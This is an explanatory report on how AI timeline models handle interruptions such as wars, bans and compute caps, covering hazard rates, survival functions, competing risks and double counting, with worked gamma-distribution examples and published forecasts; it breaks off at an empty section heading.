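# Interruptions in AI timeline models: hazard rates, random delays and the chance of no arrival

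## Arrival times, cumulative probability and hazard rates

An AI timeline model turns assumptions about technical progress, such as the growth of computing power and the rate at which researchers find better algorithms, into a probability distribution over the date of some milestone. The milestone might be AI systems becoming able to do all the coding work of the company that builds them. A war, a ban, a pandemic or a collapse in investment could delay or prevent the milestone, but equations about computing power and algorithms don't account for such events unless the modeller adds a term for them. There are several ways to do this, and two of them can give nearly the same median date even though one implies that the milestone will eventually arrive and the other allows that it may never arrive.

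### From uncertain inputs to a spread of dates

In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, Thomas Kwa uses a deliberately small model to forecast when AI will do more than 99% of the work of AI research and development. In the model, software efficiency grows with research effort, which combines human labour and computing power. As efficiency and computing power rise, the automated share of research tasks climbs along an S-shaped curve, and people concentrate on the remaining tasks, which speeds up the research again. Kwa gives ranges for the eight parameters because he does not know their exact values. For example, he puts the share of tasks already automated in January 2026 between 25% and 50%. In each run, the computer draws a value for every uncertain input, follows the equations forward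 and records the year in which automation passes 99%. Kwa's graphs show 40 such trajectories, with a median date in 2032.

This model randomly draws the inputs for each trajectory, and nothing else in it is random. The inputs determine the trajectory's arrival date, and no trajectory includes a war unless someone adds one to the model.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has the same design on a larger scale, with 33 parameters by Kwa's count. Its milestones run from an "Automated Coder", which can replace a leading AI project's whole coding staff, to superintelligence. The forecasting group runs the simulations into the 2050s and beyond and reads the spread of dates off the results. Because the output is a collection of simulated histories, the group can also discard those that no longer fit. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) kept the histories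 in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. In those histories, the median date for an AI that makes human AI researchers obsolete was February 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

The *arrival time*, T, is the number of years from now until the milestone, including any interruptions; it is infinite if the milestone never comes. The *uninterrupted arrival time*, X, is what T would be if no outside event stopped or slowed the work. For example, Kwa's summary says he expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall" or someone deliberately slows it. A wall here means stagnating inputs and no new ideas worth spending on. X already accounts for a wall because it is part of the technical work, while deliberate slowing is an interruption that makes T differ from X.

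### Cumulative probability, percentiles and the mean

The *cumulative probability* F(t) is the probability that the milestone has arrived by time t. In a simulation, it is the share of runs that have reached the milestone by then, so if 700 of 1,000 runs reach it by January 2030, F is 70% at that date. The *survival function*, S(t) = 1 − F(t), is the probability that the milestone has not yet arrived. Its name comes from medicine and demography, where the event is usually a death. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a value of S in December 2025 when he put the chance of there being no artificial general intelligence even in 2050 at 6%.

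The *density* f(t) is the slope of F. The probability that the milestone arrives within a short interval dt is f(t) × dt, so the density shows which dates are most likely as seen from today.

A *percentile* is the time at which F reaches a given percentage. F reaches 10% at the 10th percentile and 50% at the *median*. In the same December 2025 post, Eli Lifland put his 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles at 2027.5, 2032.5 and 2085. Five years separate the 10th percentile from the median, and more than fifty separate the median from the 90th. Such lopsided spreads are normal for timelines, since an arrival date cannot fall much before today but can fall arbitrarily late. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project gave a further reason, which is that projected growth in computing power and human labour is slower in later years. A trajectory that does not reach arrival while growth is fast may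 therefore need many years of slow growth to get there. Growth also slows in Kwa's inputs, where computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 but only 1.25-fold a year by 2058.

The *mean* is the average arrival time. It equals the area under the survival function, which Rodríguez derives using integration by parts in *Survival Models*, a set of Princeton course notes. The mean is a fragile statistic for timelines because it depends on exactly how late the late arrivals are. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) reported an 80% interval of 2025 to ">2050" for one of their models. A percentile can be reported this way because it depends only on rank, but calculating the mean requires knowing how far beyond 2050 the late runs fall. If some runs have no arrival, the mean is infinite.

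Rodríguez illustrates this last case with marriage. Some people never marry, so the population has no mean age at marriage, but if at least half eventually marry, it has a median, which is the age by which half of everyone has married. Among only those who marry, both a mean and a conventional median exist. The two medians differ, and so do their equivalents in a timeline forecast. The date by which half of all futures have reached the milestone depends on both the pace of progress and the chance that the milestone is never reached, while the date by which half of the futures that ever reach it have done so describes only the timing in those futures.

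### The hazard rate

Percentiles describe the distribution from where the forecaster stands now. Somebody who has waited fifteen years without seeing the milestone wants to know something else, namely how likely it is to come in the next year, given that it has not come already. That is the *hazard rate*:

h(t) = f(t) / S(t)

The numerator is the density at time t, and the denominator is the probability that the milestone has not been reached by then. h is a rate and can exceed one, but when it is small it is close to the chance of arrival per year.

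The hazard rate determines the whole distribution. During a short interval dt, a fraction h(t) × dt of the worlds still waiting reach the milestone, so S falls by h(t) × S(t) × dt. The slope of S is therefore −h(t)S(t), and dividing by S(t) shows that the slope of ln S(t) is −h(t). Since S(0) = 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, adding up these slopes from 0 to t gives

ln S(t) = −∫₀ᵗ h(u) du, and hence S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du).

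The integral is the *cumulative hazard*. With a constant hazard h, the integral equals h × t, so S(t) = exp(−ht) and the mean wait is 1/h.

The formula uses an exponential because risks over successive years do not add. If an event has a 2% chance of happening in each year in which it has not yet happened, the risks over twenty years sum to 40%, but the probability of the event is 33%. Out of 1,000 worlds, the event happens in 20 in the first year. The second year's 2% applies only to the remaining 980, which adds 19.6. By the start of the twentieth year only 681 worlds remain, and 2% of those is fewer than 14. After twenty years, 1,000 × 0.98²⁰ = 668 worlds remain, and the event has happened in the other 332. Adding the risks makes little difference over three years (6% instead of 5.9%), but over sixty years it gives an impossible 120% instead of 70%.

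A smaller mistake is to treat yearly probabilities as continuous rates. *Survival analysis*, a set of Stanford University teaching notes, points out that exp(−sum of the hazards) does not equal the survival probability when the hazards are probabilities at separate dates. Each probability p must first be converted to −ln(1 − p). This barely changes 2% a year, which becomes 2.02%, but it matters at 50% a year. The chance of no event in two such years is 25%, while exp(−1) would give 37%.

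An event may never happen even if its hazard stays above zero forever. As Rodríguez notes, the event is certain only if the cumulative hazard grows without limit. For example, a hazard that starts at 10% a year and decays as 0.1 × exp(−t/10), with t in years, never reaches zero, but its total over all time is 1. The event therefore never happens in exp(−1), or about 37%, of worlds.

Hazard rates can also be calculated from published forecasts. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's model, by then a weighted mixture of three methods, gave an Automated Coder a probability of 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Taking the second figure as 90%, the probability of no arrival falls from 30% to 10% in five years, an average hazard of ln(3)/5, or 0.22 a year. Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, found the model too confident and cut the two probabilities to 60% and 80%.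 This lowers the average hazard over the same five years by more than a third, to ln(2)/5, or 0.14 a year.

The model's implied hazard before 2030 is higher still, roughly 0.35 a year. Uncertainty about the speed of progress can make the hazard fall over time even if progress doesn't slow down in any single simulated future. If half of all futures have a constant hazard of 0.4 and half a constant 0.05, the average starts at 0.225. After five years, AI has arrived in most of the fast futures, so they no longer count towards the average. The average among the remaining futures is 0.10, although the hazard within each one hasn't changed.

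### The running example

A single invented distribution will serve for all later comparisons. Let the uninterrupted arrival time X follow a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 6 years. This is the total length of two stages of work, one after the other, each with a constant hazard of completion of one in six per year. Then

F(t) = 1 − exp(−t/6)(1 + t/6).

The 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are 3.2, 10.1 and 23.3 years, and the mean is 12 years. The milestone arrives within 10 years with probability 49.6% and within 20 years with probability 84.5%. The report uses this example because it has the long right tail of real timeline forecasts and its formulas can be solved by hand. It is not a forecast, and its median is far later than the dates the AI Futures Project now expects. All figures for it are calculated from the formula.

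Its density is f(t) = (t/36) exp(−t/6), and division by S(t) gives the hazard h(t) = t / (6(t + 6)).

| Years from now | F(t) | Density, per year | Hazard of arrival, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 20.3% | 6.0% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 49.6% | 5.2% | 10.4% |
| 20 | 84.5% | 2.0% | 12.8% |
| 40 | 99.0% | 0.1% | 14.5% |

The density peaks at six years and then falls, while the hazard keeps rising towards one in six per year. Seen from today, the milestone is very unlikely to arrive in year 40, but if it still hasn't arrived by then, the hazard is higher than in any earlier year. In that case there is an 87% chance that the first stage is complete and only the second remains, and 87% of one in six gives the 14.5% in the table. The general formula also holds here, since the integral of h from 0 to t is t/6 − ln(1 + t/6), and taking exp of its negative gives exp(−t/6)(1 +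 t/6), the survival function.

### The hazard of arrival and the hazard of interruption

The table covers only the *hazard of arrival*, which describes progress. The *hazard of interruption* is the chance per year that an outside event stops or slows the work, given that none has yet done so. Both are percentages per year and obey the exponential formula, so it is easy to attach a phrase like "2% a year" to the wrong one. A higher hazard of arrival raises F, whereas a higher hazard of interruption lowers it. A timeline model may also include yearly risks that are not interruptions. For example, Kokotajlo has wondered whether to represent new AI paradigms as a percentage chance per year of changing the trend, which would be part of the technical work.

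Medical statisticians meet the same structure when a patient may die of one disease before another can develop, and they call it *competing risks*. *Competing risks and the clinical community* presents it as one starting state with two exits, and the hazards as "momentary forces" that draw a subject towards one exit or the other. For timelines the starting state is work in progress, and the exits are arrival and derailment, an interruption after which the milestone never comes. Write λ(t) for the hazard of derailment. Cumulative hazards for different causes add, as Rodríguez notes in his lecture slides, so the probability that neither event has happened by time u is

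exp(−∫₀ᵘ [h(v) + λ(v)] dv).

Multiplying this by h(u) and integrating from 0 to t gives the probability that the milestone arrives by t. *Methods of competing risks flexible parametric modeling for estimation of the risk*, a study of first diseases among men with HIV, explains that a stronger competing hazard makes the event of interest less likely to come first, even when that event's own hazard stays the same. Using the hazard of X as h in this formula also requires assuming that derailment is no more likely in fast worlds than in slow ones. That assumption would fail if, for example, a government banned AI research because it was alarmed by progress.

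The two hazards are hard to separate when someone tries to infer the pace of progress from a finished forecast. Suppose 100 simulated worlds have not reached the milestone and 20 of them are permanently derailed. If the hazard of arrival is 10% a year in the other 80, 8 worlds reach it in the next year. A reader who sees only F(t) computes a hazard of 8%, the same figure that slower research without any derailments could produce.

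Derailment is one kind of interruption, and modellers represent interruptions in four main ways. A yearly risk of derailment applies until the milestone is reached, so slow worlds face more total risk than fast ones. A random delay adds time to X, which makes arrival later but leaves it certain if it was certain before. A fixed no-arrival probability sets T to infinity in a chosen share of worlds, whatever their speed, so F levels off below 100%. Probability left beyond the horizon, the last date for which a forecast gives figures, combines worlds where the milestone arrives later with worlds where it never arrives.

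## Settling what the uninterrupted forecast assumes

All four methods start from X, the arrival time without interruptions, but a published forecast may already allow for interruptions. If the forecasters moved their dates later to account for wars or regulation, a modeller who adds a hazard or a delay counts those interruptions twice. The forecast's stated conditions should show whether it includes them, but sometimes the forecasters haven't agreed on those conditions.

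### How the AI Futures Project changed its conditions

In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task an AI company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. They state in the caption of their main graph that they assumed no large catastrophe (such as a solar flare, a pandemic or nuclear war), no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves, and no significant disruption of supply chains. Given those assumptions, the graph is an estimate of X.

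They also published an "all-things-considered" forecast, which combined their two models with outside influences "such as geopolitics and macroeconomics". Lifland's median in it was 2030, against 2027 and 2028 from the models, and his 90th percentile was after 2050. The caption's conditions probably don't fully apply to this forecast, because excluding war, government slowdowns and supply disruptions would leave little for an allowance for geopolitics to cover. They also didn't say how much of the extra two or three years came from political trouble and how much from doubts about their own models. A reader can safely add a hazard of war to the model results, but not to the all-things-considered dates, which may already allow for war.

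The AI Futures Project kept the "all-things-considered" label when it replaced the model in December 2025. A month later, its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) defined such forecasts as forecasts of what will happen in the world, that is, of T. The group's supplementary materials also implied that the forecasts were adjusted for non-technical slowdowns. But in August 2026 the group admitted that its forecasters "hadn't thought much about this" and that some had explicitly assumed the opposite. It said its forecasts would from then on be conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, and it edited the supplementary materials to match.

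The earlier figures remain ambiguous. Kokotajlo's 6% chance that artificial general intelligence still won't exist in 2050 may or may not include worlds in which a government stops the research. If a forecaster's median moved between April and August 2026, part of the shift could come from the new condition rather than from a changed view of progress.

### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

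The AI Futures Project says it made the change because a conditional forecast is "more informative" than an attempt to weigh up various levels of slowdown. It doesn't argue the point at length, but another change in the same update helps to explain it. The group had begun to simulate the leading AI model's training run explicitly, which lets it predict the effect of policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development. Such a prediction compares a world with the policy to a world without it, and would understate the effect if the baseline already included a 30% chance of the policy. For the same reason, a government deciding whether to slow AI down has little use for a forecast that includes a guess about its own decision.

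AI researchers may also lack expertise in the non-technical factors that affect AI's path, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) warn in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Understanding training runs gives a researcher no special knowledge of the risk of war, and a conditional forecast leaves that risk for others to estimate.

The case for an unconditional forecast is that most people have to plan for T. A ministry preparing for unemployment will have to deal with whatever wars and bans happen. If the condition will probably fail, the conditional date describes a world that will probably never exist. Conditional forecasts are also hard to score. Suppose a forecaster gives 2030 as the full-speed median, a treaty slows research in 2028 and the milestone arrives in 2035. Because the condition failed, the 2035 arrival doesn't show that the forecast was right or wrong. Taken literally,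 the condition fails even if a power station's permit is slow, so the forecaster has to decide how much ordinary delay still counts as full speed.

A forecaster can serve both kinds of reader by publishing the distribution of X and then, separately, the interruptions that turn X into T. Combining the two without saying so is the worst choice, because nobody else can then separate them.

### What the AI Impacts survey asked

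Surveys have the same problem, and the exact wording of their questions resolves it. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues, several of them at the research group AI Impacts, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some questions concerned "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the questionnaire for the previous round, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the instruction directly above the request for dates was to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The 2023 survey used the same instruction, and its combined answers gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and 50% by 2047.

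Other questions, which didn't include the instruction, asked about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. The two milestones are nearly the same, and Grace and colleagues don't know why their medians are 69 years apart. They mention two possible reasons, the missing instruction and the fact that respondents first had to consider specific occupations such as surgeon and truck driver.

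The instruction is unlikely to explain most of the gap. A straight line between the two points for high-level machine intelligence gives about 30% by 2037, compared with 10% for full automation. Disruption alone would account for that difference only if respondents expected it to prevent or postpone two out of every three arrivals due in the first fourteen years. The question format, which has no bearing on disruption, also had a large effect. Among respondents given the same instruction, those who gave years for fixed probabilities put the median for high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, compared with 34 years for those who gave probabilities for fixed years.

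Still, anyone who adds a hazard to these results needs to know which question each median came from. The 2047 median is close to a forecast of X, so a hazard of major disruption should be added to it. The 2116 median already includes whatever disruption the respondents had in mind, so a further hazard would count it twice. People can easily leave out the instruction to assume no major disruption when they quote the numbers. The AI Futures Project, for example, cited the two medians in December 2025 as depending on the definition and didn't mention the instruction.

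Even the 2047 figure doesn't exclude every interruption. A ban on AI research would leave most human scientific activity running, so some respondents may have allowed for a ban while others didn't. Respondents also had to think about "feasibility, not adoption", so a law against using such machines wouldn't delay the milestone. For the survey's 39 narrower tasks, feasible meant that one of the best-resourced labs could do the task within a year if it chose to, so a task counts as feasible even if the lab decides against it.

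### Double counting through past trends

Interruptions can also enter a forecast through its data. Lifland and Jurkovic extrapolated METR's measurements of the length of task that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. That length doubled about every 7 months over 2019–2025 and about every 3.5 months from 2024 onward, and they settled on a median estimate of 4.5 months. Their forecast assumes no pandemic, but the longer series includes Covid-19. If the pandemic slowed AI research, the 7-month figure already includes some of the delay that the forecast is meant to exclude. If it had no effect, or drew money into computing, there is no such delay to remove. The faster trend since 2024 doesn't settle the question, because it has other plausible causes. Kokotajlo, writing for the AI Futures Project, leaned towards attributing it to the companies' rapid expansion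 of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

Suppose AI capability doubles twice a year when work proceeds normally, and the data cover six years, one of which was lost to a shock. The data then show 10 doublings in six years, or 1.67 a year. If the milestone is 20 doublings away, it needs 10 years of normal work, but the fitted trend gives 12. That is already the right forecast if the future also loses one year in six. A modeller who mistakes it for an uninterrupted forecast and adds time for interruptions counts the lost time twice and gets 14.4 years. If the running example's median of 10.1 years came from a trend with the same share of lost years, the true uninterrupted median would be 8.4 years, and the double-counted one would be 12.1.

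Only delays and slowdowns can be double counted in this way. A permanent stop can't be part of a past trend, because there would have been no later progress to measure. A modeller can therefore add a hazard of derailment to a fitted trend without counting it twice, unless the forecaster has already allowed for it by judgement.

Technical obstacles raise the same issue. In the August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, Halstead considered whether AI systems' poor reasoning habits and unreliable alignment might become the bottleneck for an Automated Coder. He noted that these problems had already held back the measured speed-up in coding, so the trend should already reflect them. The forecast would need a further adjustment only if these problems eased more slowly than the rest of the technology improved and began to hold it back more than before.

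The same reasoning applies to any interruption. If nothing like it happened in the years that supplied the data, the trend includes no delay from it, and the modeller should add the full term. If similar events did happen, the modeller should add only the expected change in their frequency or severity. In the made-up case, a modeller who expects to lose one year in three from now on should add 3 years to the fitted 12, because 10 years of normal work will then take 15. Applying the whole new rate to the fitted trend would give 18 years instead of 15.

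A modeller can check for double counting by refitting the trend without the disturbed years. If the forecast moves by a few months, double counting hardly matters, but if it moves by several years, the modeller should publish both versions. The check is rough because AI trends often rest on a few dozen data points or fewer, and because a slump may be followed by a burst of postponed work. Removing the slump but keeping the burst makes uninterrupted progress look too fast.

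The forecaster's explicit assumptions need checking as well. Lifland and Jurkovic halved the growth rate of computing power from 2029 onward because they doubted that investment could keep rising so quickly. A modeller who adds a risk of an investment slump to their forecast should count only the slowdown beyond this halving.

### Sorting interruptions by what they do

Once the baseline is clear, the choice of method depends much more on how an interruption affects AI research than on what causes it. A war, for example, could end the research permanently, halt it for three years or make chips scarce, and each outcome needs different mathematics.

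| Behaviour | Example | Effect on T | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent stop | A lasting worldwide ban | T becomes infinite | A yearly risk of derailment if the danger builds up while work continues; a fixed no-arrival probability if it doesn't depend on how long the work takes |
| Temporary stop | A three-year moratorium | T is X plus the length of the stop, if the stop begins before arrival | A random delay |
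| Slower progress | A cap on computing power | The remaining work takes longer, so slow worlds lose the most time | Slower growth inside the technical model, or a delay that increases with the remaining work |
| Missed deadline | Any of the above, judged at a fixed date | T may be finite or infinite | The chance of avoiding each interruption, for that date only |

Temporary stops and slowdowns are easy to confuse because they can produce the same median. Suppose that in the running example all work stops for three years, starting in year 5. The median moves from 10.1 to 13.1 years. If work instead continues at half speed from year 5 to year 11, it also loses three years, and the median is the same. But the probability of arrival by year 8 is 20.3% with the stop and 29.5% with the slowdown, because in some worlds so little work remained that it could be finished at half speed by then. If the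 slowdown never ends, no single delay can represent it, because the delay grows with X. It is about 5 years in a world where X is 10.1 years and about 18 years where X is 23.3.

The same event can make the milestone miss an early deadline but not a later one. The three-year stop makes 18% of worlds miss a deadline in year 8 that they would otherwise have met. For a deadline in year 40, the figure is 0.5%. The probability of missing a particular deadline therefore can't be used as the probability that the milestone never arrives, even though some authors say that such events "derail" the milestone.

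### Where current proposals fit

Policies that reduce the computing power available to AI developers are a clear case of slower progress. The AI Futures Project now wants to evaluate such policies with its model. The modeller can lower the projected computing power and rerun the simulation. The delay will be longer in the simulated worlds where progress depends most on computing power.

OpenAI's recent proposal is harder to classify. In *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though they also think it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI companies would agree on the limits and would need safeguards in place before each step up. A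 week earlier, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a shared yardstick for industry-wide limits.

If the Automated Coder falls below the first limit, the agreement doesn't delay it. For a milestone above a limit, the agreement stops progress until developers have adequate safeguards, so a random delay fits best. If they never develop those safeguards, the stop is permanent, and the modeller needs a no-arrival probability for that share of worlds. These effects apply only in worlds where the companies reach an agreement and keep to it.

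A yearly hazard would fit poorly, because capability triggers the stop and fast worlds reach that capability sooner. In the running example, if the limit falls between the two stages of work and the safeguards take two years, arrival comes two years later in every world, and the 10th percentile moves from 3.2 to 5.2 years. A two-year moratorium starting in year 5 would leave that percentile at 3.2 years, because arrival would already have happened in a fifth of the worlds.

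If, as Halstead worries, unreliable alignment is holding back an Automated Coder, developers would have to do much of the safeguard work anyway before they could hand all their coding to it. The time that work takes is then part of X, and only the waiting beyond it counts as delay.

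## A yearly risk of permanent derailment

The simplest way to model a permanent stop is to assume that every year of unfinished work carries the same small chance of one. The cause might be a worldwide ban that no later government lifts, or a war from which industry never recovers. L denotes this constant hazard of derailment. The running example uses L = 2% a year, which makes the effects easy to see but is higher than most evidence on wars and pandemics supports.

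### From a yearly risk to a ceiling

A future in which uninterrupted work would take x years reaches the milestone only if no derailment happens during those x years. With a constant hazard L, the probability of that is exp(−Lx). At 2% a year, the chance of reaching the milestone is 94% for a future that needs 3.2 years of work, 82% for one that needs 10.1 years, and 63% for one that needs 23.3 years.

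A forecast covers many such futures. The share that would arrive between x and x + dx is f_X(x) × dx, where f_X is the density of the uninterrupted arrival time, and derailment leaves a fraction exp(−Lx) of that share. Adding up the contributions from now until t gives

F_T(t) = ∫₀ᵗ f_X(x) exp(−Lx) dx.

As t grows, this approaches the ceiling, E[exp(−LX)], which is the chance of surviving until arrival, averaged over all values of X. This average is the Laplace transform of X, and reference books list it for the standard distributions, so a modeller can often look up the ceiling.

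In the running example, f_X(x) is (x/36) exp(−x/6), and multiplying it by exp(−Lx) changes only the exponent. With b = 1/6 + L, the integral comes to

F_T(t) = [1 − exp(−bt)(1 + bt)] / (1 + 6L)².

The bracket rises towards 1, so the probability of arrival approaches a limit of 1/(1 + 6L)². At L = 0.02 that limit is 1/1.12², or 79.7%, which leaves a 20.3% probability of no arrival.

Calculating the example's two stages separately gives the same answer. In each stage, the hazard of completion is one in six per year and the hazard of derailment is 0.02 per year. For two constant hazards λ₁ and λ₂, *Competing risks and the clinical community* gives the probability that the first event has happened by time t, without the second happening before it, as λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂) × (1 − exp(−(λ₁ + λ₂)t)). As t increases, this approaches λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂), so the probability of eventually completing a stage without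 derailment is 0.1667/0.1867, or 89.3%. The probability of completing both stages is 0.893², or 79.7%.

| Years from now | Arrived, no derailment risk | Arrived, 2% risk a year | Derailed before arrival | Work still in progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.3% | 19.1% | 8.8% | 72.1% |
| 10 | 49.6% | 44.4% | 14.4% | 41.2% |
| 20 | 84.5% | 70.7% | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| 40 | 99.0% | 79.3% | 20.2% | 0.4% |
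| No limit | 100% | 79.7% | 20.3% | 0% |

The median rises only from 10.1 to 11.4 years, so on its own it understates the risk. The 75th percentile rises from 16.2 to 24.3 years. The mean is infinite, and there is no 90th percentile because the cumulative probability of arrival never reaches 90%. If L exceeds 6.9% a year, that probability never reaches 50%, so there is no median either.

A yearly hazard removes more probability from a forecast with a longer tail. Eli Lifland's December 2025 forecast put the median about seven years away and the 90th percentile about 59 years away. If those dates described uninterrupted progress, a 2% yearly hazard would prevent 12% of the arrivals due at the median date and 69% of those due at the 90th percentile.

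In a simulation, the modeller can draw a derailment date for each run from an exponential distribution with mean 1/L, here 50 years, and count an arrival only if X comes first. Weighting every run by exp(−Lx) instead gives the same curve with less random noise. Either way, the modeller must divide by the full number of runs.

### Why the successful futures look faster

Among the futures that reach the milestone, the median arrival time is 9.0 years, about a year earlier than the 10.1 years in the forecast without the risk. The median is earlier because slow futures are exposed to the hazard for longer, so derailment removes a larger share of them. Research in each future goes no faster.

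If we split 1,000 futures at the uninterrupted median, derailment stops 53 of the 500 faster ones and 150 of the 500 slower ones. That leaves 447 faster and 350 slower arrivals, 797 in total, and the middle one, the 399th, now lies in the faster group. Arrival times in these remaining futures follow a gamma distribution with the same shape as before, but a scale of 5.36 years instead of 6.

If a modeller reports only a simulation's successful runs, adding a yearly risk of derailment will therefore make the reported date earlier, and a higher risk will make it earlier still. At a risk of 10% a year, 61% of runs never reach the milestone, and the median arrival time among the rest falls to 6.3 years. A reader who saw only that median would expect the milestone soon, even though the model implies that it will probably never be reached.

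This mistake is easy to make in code. If a run without an arrival leaves a blank in the results, many statistical functions skip it and compute the median of the remaining runs. Recording infinity instead keeps the run in the ranking, so the median of all runs comes out correctly at 11.4 years. Both medians are legitimate, but a forecast that gives the 9.0 years should report the 20.3% alongside it.

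### Derailed futures are not missing data

Medical statisticians study this problem under the name competing risks. *Tutorial in biostatistics* (Putter, Fiocco and Geskus, 2007), a standard introduction, reports that Bernoulli studied how mortality would change if smallpox disappeared as early as the 18th century. It defines the *cause-specific hazard* as the rate at which one event happens among subjects who have had none of the competing events. The *cumulative incidence* is the probability that this event has happened by time t, before any competing event. For timelines, the hazard of arrival while work continues is a cause-specific hazard, and F_T(t) is a cumulative incidence. Putter and colleagues note that a cumulative incidence stays below one even in the long run, and its long-run limit is the ceiling on F_T(t).

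A change in one hazard also shifts the curve for the competing event, as *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) explains. In a hypothetical trial from *Competing risks and the clinical community*, patients on placebo die of the disease under study at a rate of 1 and of other causes at a rate of 0.5. A treatment halves the first rate and leaves the second unchanged. By the formula for constant hazards, the share of patients who eventually die of other causes then rises from a third to a half, because more of them live long enough to do so.

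Slower research also makes derailment more likely. If both stages of the running example take twice as long on average and L stays at 2%, the no-arrival probability rises from 20.3% to 35.0%.

Putter and colleagues warn most against treating patients who die of another cause as *censored*. Statisticians usually treat a patient who moves away during a study as censored, because the event may still happen but nobody will observe it. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, the usual method for such data, assumes that censored patients face the same future risks as those who remain. That is often reasonable for someone who has moved away, but it is wrong for someone who has died of another cause, because that person will never have the event.

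Putter and colleagues use data on 329 HIV-positive men in Amsterdam to show how large the error can be. They looked at whether AIDS or a more dangerous form of the virus came first, and censored each event when estimating the other. After 13 years the estimated probabilities were 56.7% and 49.6%. These sum to more than 100%, which is impossible because only one event can come first. The correct cumulative incidences were 40.8% and 37.5%.

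A timeline modeller makes the same mistake by treating derailed runs as runs whose arrival the simulation failed to record. In the running example, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of arrival within 20 years would be 84.5% instead of 70.7%. Estimating derailment the same way would give 33.0% instead of 18.9%, and the two estimates would add up to an impossible 117.5%. Experts make this mistake too. *Competing risks and the clinical community* examined 50 studies from leading medical journals and found problems with competing risks in 35 of them, including 24 that used the Kaplan–Meier estimator in this way.

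The 84.5% is the forecast for X, the arrival time in a world without derailment. But estimating it from a record of derailed and successful projects requires assuming that arrival and derailment are independent. Putter and colleagues point out that the record can't test this assumption, because for any model in which the two are related, there is another in which they are independent that fits equally well.

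The imagined world is also less definite than it seems. *Competing risks and the clinical community* gives the example of a world without deaths from lung cancer. If a new drug prevented them, deaths from heart disease would continue as before, but if people stopped smoking, deaths from heart disease would fall too. Similarly, "no ban on AI research" could describe a world in which governments failed to agree on a ban, or one in which AI improved too slowly to alarm anybody and the milestone would come later.

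The quantity 1 − F_T(t) includes the chance that work has been derailed, so it is also a mistake to read it as the chance that work is still under way. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* warns that one minus a cumulative incidence combines subjects who have had neither event with those who have had the competing event. In year 20 of the running example, the 29.3% chance of no arrival consists of a 10.4% chance that work continues and an 18.9% chance that it has been derailed.

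### Hazards that change over time

Few real dangers stay constant for decades. If the hazard of derailment is λ(t), the modeller replaces Lx with the cumulative hazard up to x, so that

F_T(t) = ∫₀ᵗ f_X(x) exp(−∫₀ˣ λ(u) du) dx.

The chance of no arrival depends on the timing of the hazard as well as its average. If the hazard is 4% a year for the first ten years and zero afterwards, the no-arrival probability is 26.5% and the median is 13.3 years. If it is zero for the first ten years and 4% a year afterwards, the no-arrival probability is 12.7% and the median stays at 10.1 years. Both schedules average 2% a year over the first two decades, but under the second, arrival has already happened in about half of the futures before the hazard begins.

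*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) builds such a schedule for pandemics caused by genetically engineered germs. It assumes that the yearly rate starts low and jumps when a "time of perils" begins, some time after 2030. It calculates both rates from published forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100. The initial rate is 0.04% a year based on the forecasts of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, and 0.18% based on those of domain experts. A later start to the time of perils implies a higher rate afterwards.

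Before calculating the rates, the paper also adjusts the forecasts for the chance that humanity goes extinct or AI transforms the world first, since it assumes no such pandemics would occur after that. A timeline modeller needs the same adjustment because a forecast of disaster by 2100 includes disasters after the milestone, and L should cover only the years before it.

*My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, a pseudonymous post, applies a changing hazard to a single person. The author simulated the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), with a median of 2034, alongside a yearly risk of death that rises with age, taken from US actuarial tables. Someone born in 2001 died before AGI arrived in 10% of runs. The share was higher for people born earlier, because they face a higher risk of death over the same years.

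A hazard can also depend on progress instead of the calendar. Governments may ignore AI research for years and then consider a ban when the milestone looks close. If derailment in the running example is impossible during the first stage of work and has a hazard of 4% a year during the second, the ceiling is 0.1667/0.2067, or 80.6%, the median is 11.4 years, and the probability of arrival within ten years is 44.5%. All three are almost the same as with a constant hazard of 2% a year, so it would be hard to tell from a published curve which model produced it.

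The two models give different results when the first stage slows down. Suppose it takes twice as long on average, perhaps because chips are scarce. With a constant risk of 2% a year, the no-arrival probability rises from 20.3% to 28.0% because the risk applies for more years. If the risk starts only in the second stage, the probability stays at 19.4%. Anyone using a timeline model to judge a policy that slows research therefore has to decide what triggers a derailment, and a simulation has to record when each run enters the dangerous stage.

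### Uncertainty about the rate

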